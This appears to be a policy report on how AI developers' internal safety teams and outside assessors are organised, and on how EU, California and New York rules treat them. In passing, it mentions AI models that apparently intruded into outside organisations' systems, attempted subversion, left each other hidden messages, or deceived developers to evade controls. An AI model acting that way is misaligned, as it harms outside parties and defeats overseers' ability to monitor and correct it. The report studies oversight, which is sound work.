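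Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, called Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". Chen also said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued.

The disagreement may partly be about timing. OpenAI had described a two-stage assessment, so Chen could have meant that access would start narrow and widen later. But under the November announcement, the first stage alone was to include access to selected "models" and "checkpoints", both plural, as well as monitoring systems and flagged behaviour. If Meinke's description is accurate, the first stage is now narrower than announced. Access to part of one training process might support a conclusion about that model's incentives, but it could not establish whether other models had attempted subversion while employees were using them.

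In their October letter, the dismissed researchers warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors "much more limited access and scope". Later that month, Balesni and Korbak told Roose and Newton (2026) in an interview that the independent audits were not going well. No public evidence shows that the dismissals caused the narrower terms, and ordinary caution about leaks could also explain them.

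### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Before its September pledge, Anthropic had already let METR's tester in for three weeks. In November, METR also published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which increased concern that the leading companies were getting close to having AI build its successors by itself. These are substantial pieces of outside work, but much less is public about the terms of Anthropic's promised programme than about those of OpenAI's pilot, so nobody can yet judge whether its assessors will get more access than Apollo did.

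EconoTimes reported on December 4 that Anthropic had introduced a 14-day wait before newly trained frontier models can be used for research. Unlike the 24-hour hold on Mythos Preview, two weeks would be long enough for outside assessors to run a few slow experiments and read some of the transcripts, if Anthropic gave them access.

Google DeepMind gave METR access to its most capable internal models for the frontier risk report, but it is not known to have let assessors into its offices on terms like OpenAI's.

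### How such an assessor compares with an internal team

The table compares an OpenAI safety team with the pilot's assessors, using the terms that Apollo and Transluce have described.

| | Internal safety team | Embedded assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Broad and continuous, though not unlimited; includes informal contact with colleagues | Agreed models and records for a fixed period; OpenAI decides on further requests |
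| Pay | Salary and often company shares | Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI |
| Dismissal | OpenAI can dismiss them | Another organisation employs them, but OpenAI can decline to extend the arrangement |
| Publication | Normally needs the company's permission | Own report, subject to redactions, with a right to explain the limits |
| Launch decision | Supplies evidence and advice to the people who recommend and decide | No known vote; Transluce's findings go to a committee that can halt a release |

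Outside assessors do have more independence than a developer's own staff. Meinke publicly accused OpenAI of shrinking an assessment while negotiating with it, which would be risky for one of OpenAI's own researchers. The worst likely consequence for Apollo is losing access, but that could be a serious loss because organisations that study frontier models need access to them. A developer that can grant or withhold a second visit therefore has some influence over an assessor even if it pays nothing. Transluce will write its first report while the terms of its 2027 assessment are still open. OpenAI could reduce this pressure by publishing a promise to readmit assessors regardless of their findings.

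Internal staff are still better placed than outside assessors to notice problems that nobody has asked about. They are present when a training run behaves strangely, and they remember what the previous model did. A good arrangement would let them report what they notice to the assessor, who could publish it or take it to the board. OpenAI's interview rules make this difficult, because the employees most likely to have noticed something unusual may not be on the approved list.

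Neither group can stop a launch, and the assessors may not report in time. If a model moves from first warning to release as quickly as Astra did, a four-month assessment could begin before the warning and end long after customers have the model. OpenAI could ask its assessors to send the Safety and Security Committee a short interim memo before each major launch, stating what they have found so far and what they could not see.

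## What laws and codes require of internal safety functions

Companies chose most of the arrangements described so far and can change them. By late 2026 the European Union and California had rules on safety work inside AI developers, and New York's were due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The EU's code of practice, the most detailed of the three, separates the executive who monitors risk from research and product development and lists what a model's testers should receive. The two American laws mainly require a company to publish its own procedures and follow them. Unlike bank rules for risk officers, none of the three regulates who can dismiss the head of a safety team or set that person's pay.

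### Four duties in the EU code

The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The obligations are broad, so independent experts wrote a code of practice as one way for companies to meet them. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the code and a statement from its lead drafters. They expected that part to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

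Commitment 8 of the chapter divides responsibility for risk into four duties, much as banks divide it into three lines under a board.

| Duty | What it involves | Who should hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company manages risk | A board committee or another suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | Executives who run the risky activities, such as the head of research |
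| Support and monitoring | Helping with that work and checking it, including through risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or products |
| Assurance | Telling the board or independent body whether the company's measures are adequate | Someone such as a chief auditor, with internal audit staff and outside help as appropriate |

Suppose a new model might help people make a dangerous virus. The head of research owns the risk and must make sure safeguards exist. The chief risk officer assesses how well the safeguards work. The chief auditor checks whether staff ran the promised tests on the right version of the model, and reports to the board's committee. Commitment 8 does not give the risk officer or the auditor the power to stop the launch.

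The strictest requirement is that the monitoring executive must not also run research or products, so Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, could not fill this role. OpenAI may have given it to someone else, such as its chief compliance officer. The rule applies only to that executive, so the employees who run the tests could still report to a research manager.

Under the code, a company that follows the arrangement in the table is presumed to have divided responsibility properly. A company can instead use a different arrangement and try to show that its division is clear and suits its structure.

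The code also requires a company's management bodies to oversee the resources given to people with these duties, including staff, money, information and computing power. This would make the company's leadership accountable for a shortage like the one OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly faced. But the code sets no minimum and requires only that resources be "appropriate" to the risk.

Independence for ordinary safety staff appears only among the examples of a healthy risk culture. Other examples are anonymous surveys in which staff feel comfortable raising concerns, and not retaliating against people who report systemic risks to the authorities. A company might point to these indicators, but it does not have to show all of them.

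### What evaluation teams should receive

The chapter's appendix on model evaluation is more concrete. It applies to a company's own testers and, with some security conditions, to outside ones. They should receive:

- **Access to the model.** As appropriate, this includes activations, gradients, the model's written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards.
- **Information.** This includes the model's specifications, relevant training data and earlier test results.
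- **Time.** At least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.
- **Computing power and staff.** The team needs enough to repeat tests, run them in parallel and fix software faults that make a model look less capable than it is.

The appendix also lists retraining as one way to bring out a model's full abilities, so it covers the two kinds of access that helped most in the auditing experiments, training data and retraining. It does not list records of how staff use the model, although Anthropic found its most worrying incidents with Mythos Preview in such records.

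Twenty business days is about four times as long as OpenAI's safety team reportedly had to test GPT-4o for catastrophic risks in 2024. A team facing a similar launch date could now cite a number its employer had accepted. However, the number is an example, not a fixed minimum, and phrases such as "as appropriate" also give companies wide discretion over access.

These conditions apply to the full risk assessment, which a company must complete before it puts a model on the EU market. For earlier stages of development, the code allows lighter tests, such as automated ones, at points the company chooses. A company could therefore let its staff use a model for weeks before it has to give its evaluation team the full 20 days.

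Companies must also have independent outsiders evaluate the model, unless it is at least as safe as an earlier one or they cannot find anyone qualified. The code requires that these outsiders have no financial, operational or managerial dependence on the company, and that they be free of its control when they reach their conclusions. Employees cannot meet this standard, but Commitment 8 does not set a weaker one for them, comparable to the four grades of independence that carmakers use.

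### Signatories and enforcement

The code is voluntary, but the Commission and the member states' AI Board have confirmed that companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign.

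A company that refuses to sign the code has to explain how else it meets the act, for instance by comparing its measures with the code's. The European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) warns that such companies may face more requests for information and for access to their models. This gives developers a fairly good reason to sign, although signatories can withdraw at any time.

The obligations began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models and order changes. It can also restrict a model's availability and fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

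The office is small for this job. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July. The code's lead drafters had urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 and to recruit technical experts much faster.

The AI Office started quickly, sending its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also opened a whistleblower channel, which the code's drafters had recommended. People who work with AI providers can use it to report suspected breaches confidentially, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. An employee whose manager does not pass on a warning can therefore take it to the office.

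The first serious test concerns the Hugging Face attack and another incident that summer, in which an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In November the Commission asked for more information, including how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

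Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Lawyers disagree about whether the act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This matters greatly for safety teams because, if the exemption covers tests of unreleased models, the act barely regulates the stage of development where OpenAI's worst known failure occurred.

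The code requires signatories to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments and show them to the AI Office on request. If the act applies, the office could ask who approved OpenAI's restart of cybersecurity evaluations on July 7, and on what evidence. The public still doesn't know either.

### California's SB 53

California's law has applied since January 1, 2026. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework that explains how they manage the risk of a catastrophe, meaning a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion of damage.

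The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten topics for the framework. Three of them concern internal decisions:

- how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company
- what internal governance practices ensure that staff carry out the framework
- how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

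The law does not define good governance. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, the bill sets no particular standards and requires developers only to explain "whether and how" they manage these risks. A company could lawfully describe a safety team that reports to the head of research and has no say over launches, as long as the description was accurate.

The law does make the description binding. A large developer must comply with its own framework, and must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for companies of this size, though a lawsuit would also bring bad publicity and demands for documents.

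Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. These confidential summaries give officials an early view of models that the public may never see, but the officials depend on the company's own assessment.

California's incident reporting rule is narrower than the EU code's. California requires a report within 15 days of discovering a "critical safety incident", which mostly means one that caused injury, death or a catastrophe. The term also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke this, and only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute whether the Hugging Face attack qualifies. The EU code requires a report on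 any serious cybersecurity breach within five days of the company learning that its model was involved.

### Employees who assess critical risks

SB 53 protects safety staff most strongly through its employment provisions, which cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against these employees, or use a contract to silence them, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that it has broken the law. They can report to state or federal authorities, or to someone inside the company who has authority over them or the power to investigate.

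Large developers must also have an internal channel for anonymous reports. Each month, the company must update the person who made the report. At least every quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused of wrongdoing. This gives a safety researcher a route to the board that does not depend on the head of research, but a quarter is a long time to wait if a launch is days away.

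The definition of a covered employee may exclude people who notice a danger but don't assess risk as part of their job, such as an engineer who maintains the servers and sees that test agents are leaving each other messages. They would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct but not necessarily reports of conduct that is dangerous but legal.

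### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026. The bill lawmakers first passed would have barred developers from releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). That rule would have given a safety team's warning more legal weight, because a company that ignored the warning might have been breaking the law.

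According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amended act closely follows California's. From January 1, 2027, large developers must publish a framework and comply with it.

New York's act differs in giving broad authority to write and enforce rules to the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. This could become important because the department's officials know how banks protect their risk officers and auditors, and they could ask AI companies for more detail about how those companies protect similar staff. It is unclear whether they will, or how far the act would let them go.

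### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 to satisfy both California's law and the EU code, so the document is a useful test of how much a company has to disclose about its safety function. It discloses little, and its section on responsibility is less than a page long. That section names the American company responsible for compliance in California and the Irish subsidiary responsible for it in the EU, whose board exercises oversight "for EU purposes".

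The framework clearly assigns only one of the code's four duties, oversight. It does not name an executive who owns the risks, an executive who monitors them, or anyone who provides assurance to the board, although it mentions legal and compliance reviews. It sets no conditions for the safety team's independence, such as whom the team reports to or who can overrule it. For more detail, it refers readers to an appendix of the older Preparedness Framework.

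The choice of the Irish board is also hard to assess. The framework does not identify its directors or indicate whether any come from outside OpenAI, whether they have technical staff, or what happens if they object to a model that managers in San Francisco want to release. Since the subsidiary is the legal provider of OpenAI's models in the EU, its directors could presumably refuse to offer a model there. The framework mentions the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt releases, only as a recipient of material updates to the document.

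OpenAI's framework says a model "may be approved" for continued development and use by staff if the remaining risk is acceptable, but it doesn't identify who approves it. The framework covers internal models only "in some cases", for risks that come from getting around oversight. It also says OpenAI "may" seek input from outside experts, whereas the EU code generally requires outside evaluations.

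This brevity is defensible because, for EU purposes, the document is a public summary of a fuller framework, and the version OpenAI gave the AI Office may name all four holders. When it published the new document, OpenAI also described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. But this does not help an outsider check the arrangements. The new framework lists the head of safety systems and the head of preparedness among those who can propose changes to it, and by August both people had left those posts.

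Under Anthropic's voluntary policy, the scaling officer approves launches and the trust can request an outside review. Nathan Calvin says the company's separate compliance framework contains nothing binding on internal deployment. OpenAI's framework does set a general condition that risks must be acceptable before internal use, though with the exceptions and the unnamed approver described above. Neither framework is known to give a safety team protection that the company could not remove by rewriting its own rules.

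The two companies have a similar incentive to keep specific promises out of the framework that California requires them to publish. A developer must comply with its framework, so each specific promise in it creates a way to break the law. A promise that appears only in a voluntary policy carries less legal risk, though the ban on misleading statements still covers anything a developer states about how it manages catastrophic risk.

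A fuller filing would be easy to write. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer, has separate sections on responsibilities, resources and risk culture. OpenAI's public document has no section on resources or risk culture.

### The developers' own standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body for AI safety that would operate without government oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its name will apparently be the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It is not clear whether its standards would cover the position of internal safety teams or only technical matters such as tests and security.

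Developers know more than regulators about how their safety teams work, and a shared standard could help with a problem that no company can easily solve alone. If all three had to give safety staff 20 days before a launch, none would lose ground to the others. But the founders would be writing their own rules and would be tempted to choose ones they already meet.

Such standards could also gain legal force indirectly. California's law requires each framework to explain how the company incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". The EU code defines best practice as whatever developers of these models accept as best at the time. If the three largest developers agreed that a safety team may report to the head of research, a regulator would find it harder to argue that this arrangement was inadequate.

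### Are light duties enough?

The case for light duties is that nobody yet knows how best to organise a safety team, or even whether to embed its members among researchers. A detailed law could force every company into the wrong arrangement, and it would have to suit companies as different as one controlled by a nonprofit, one with a trust and a division of Google. Published frameworks also let regulators compare companies' practices before writing stricter rules. The code's drafters wanted a review about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases, because they expected methods to change.

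Critics answer that companies can meet such duties on paper. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) called SB 53 "foundational but limited" and asked whether a law centred on disclosure can deal with catastrophic risk. In a November 2026 open letter, summarised by Uuk, several European civil society groups pointed out that the EU's most demanding obligations rely on companies' declarations about themselves. They wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

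A company could satisfy the EU code's separation rule by appointing a chief risk officer who has three staff and whom the chief executive could dismiss immediately after an unwelcome report. Research on banks gives little reason to expect such an officer to achieve much.

Uncertainty about the science is a good reason to keep particular tests out of the law, since they may be obsolete within a year. It is a much weaker reason to leave out rules on who appoints, pays and dismisses the person in charge of checking, because new models don't change those questions. The Commission has promised to review the code at least every two years, so a review is due by the summer of 2027. The Commission could use it to propose that the board approve the appointment and dismissal of the monitoring executive. This would restrict a company very little unless it wanted to remove someone for objecting.
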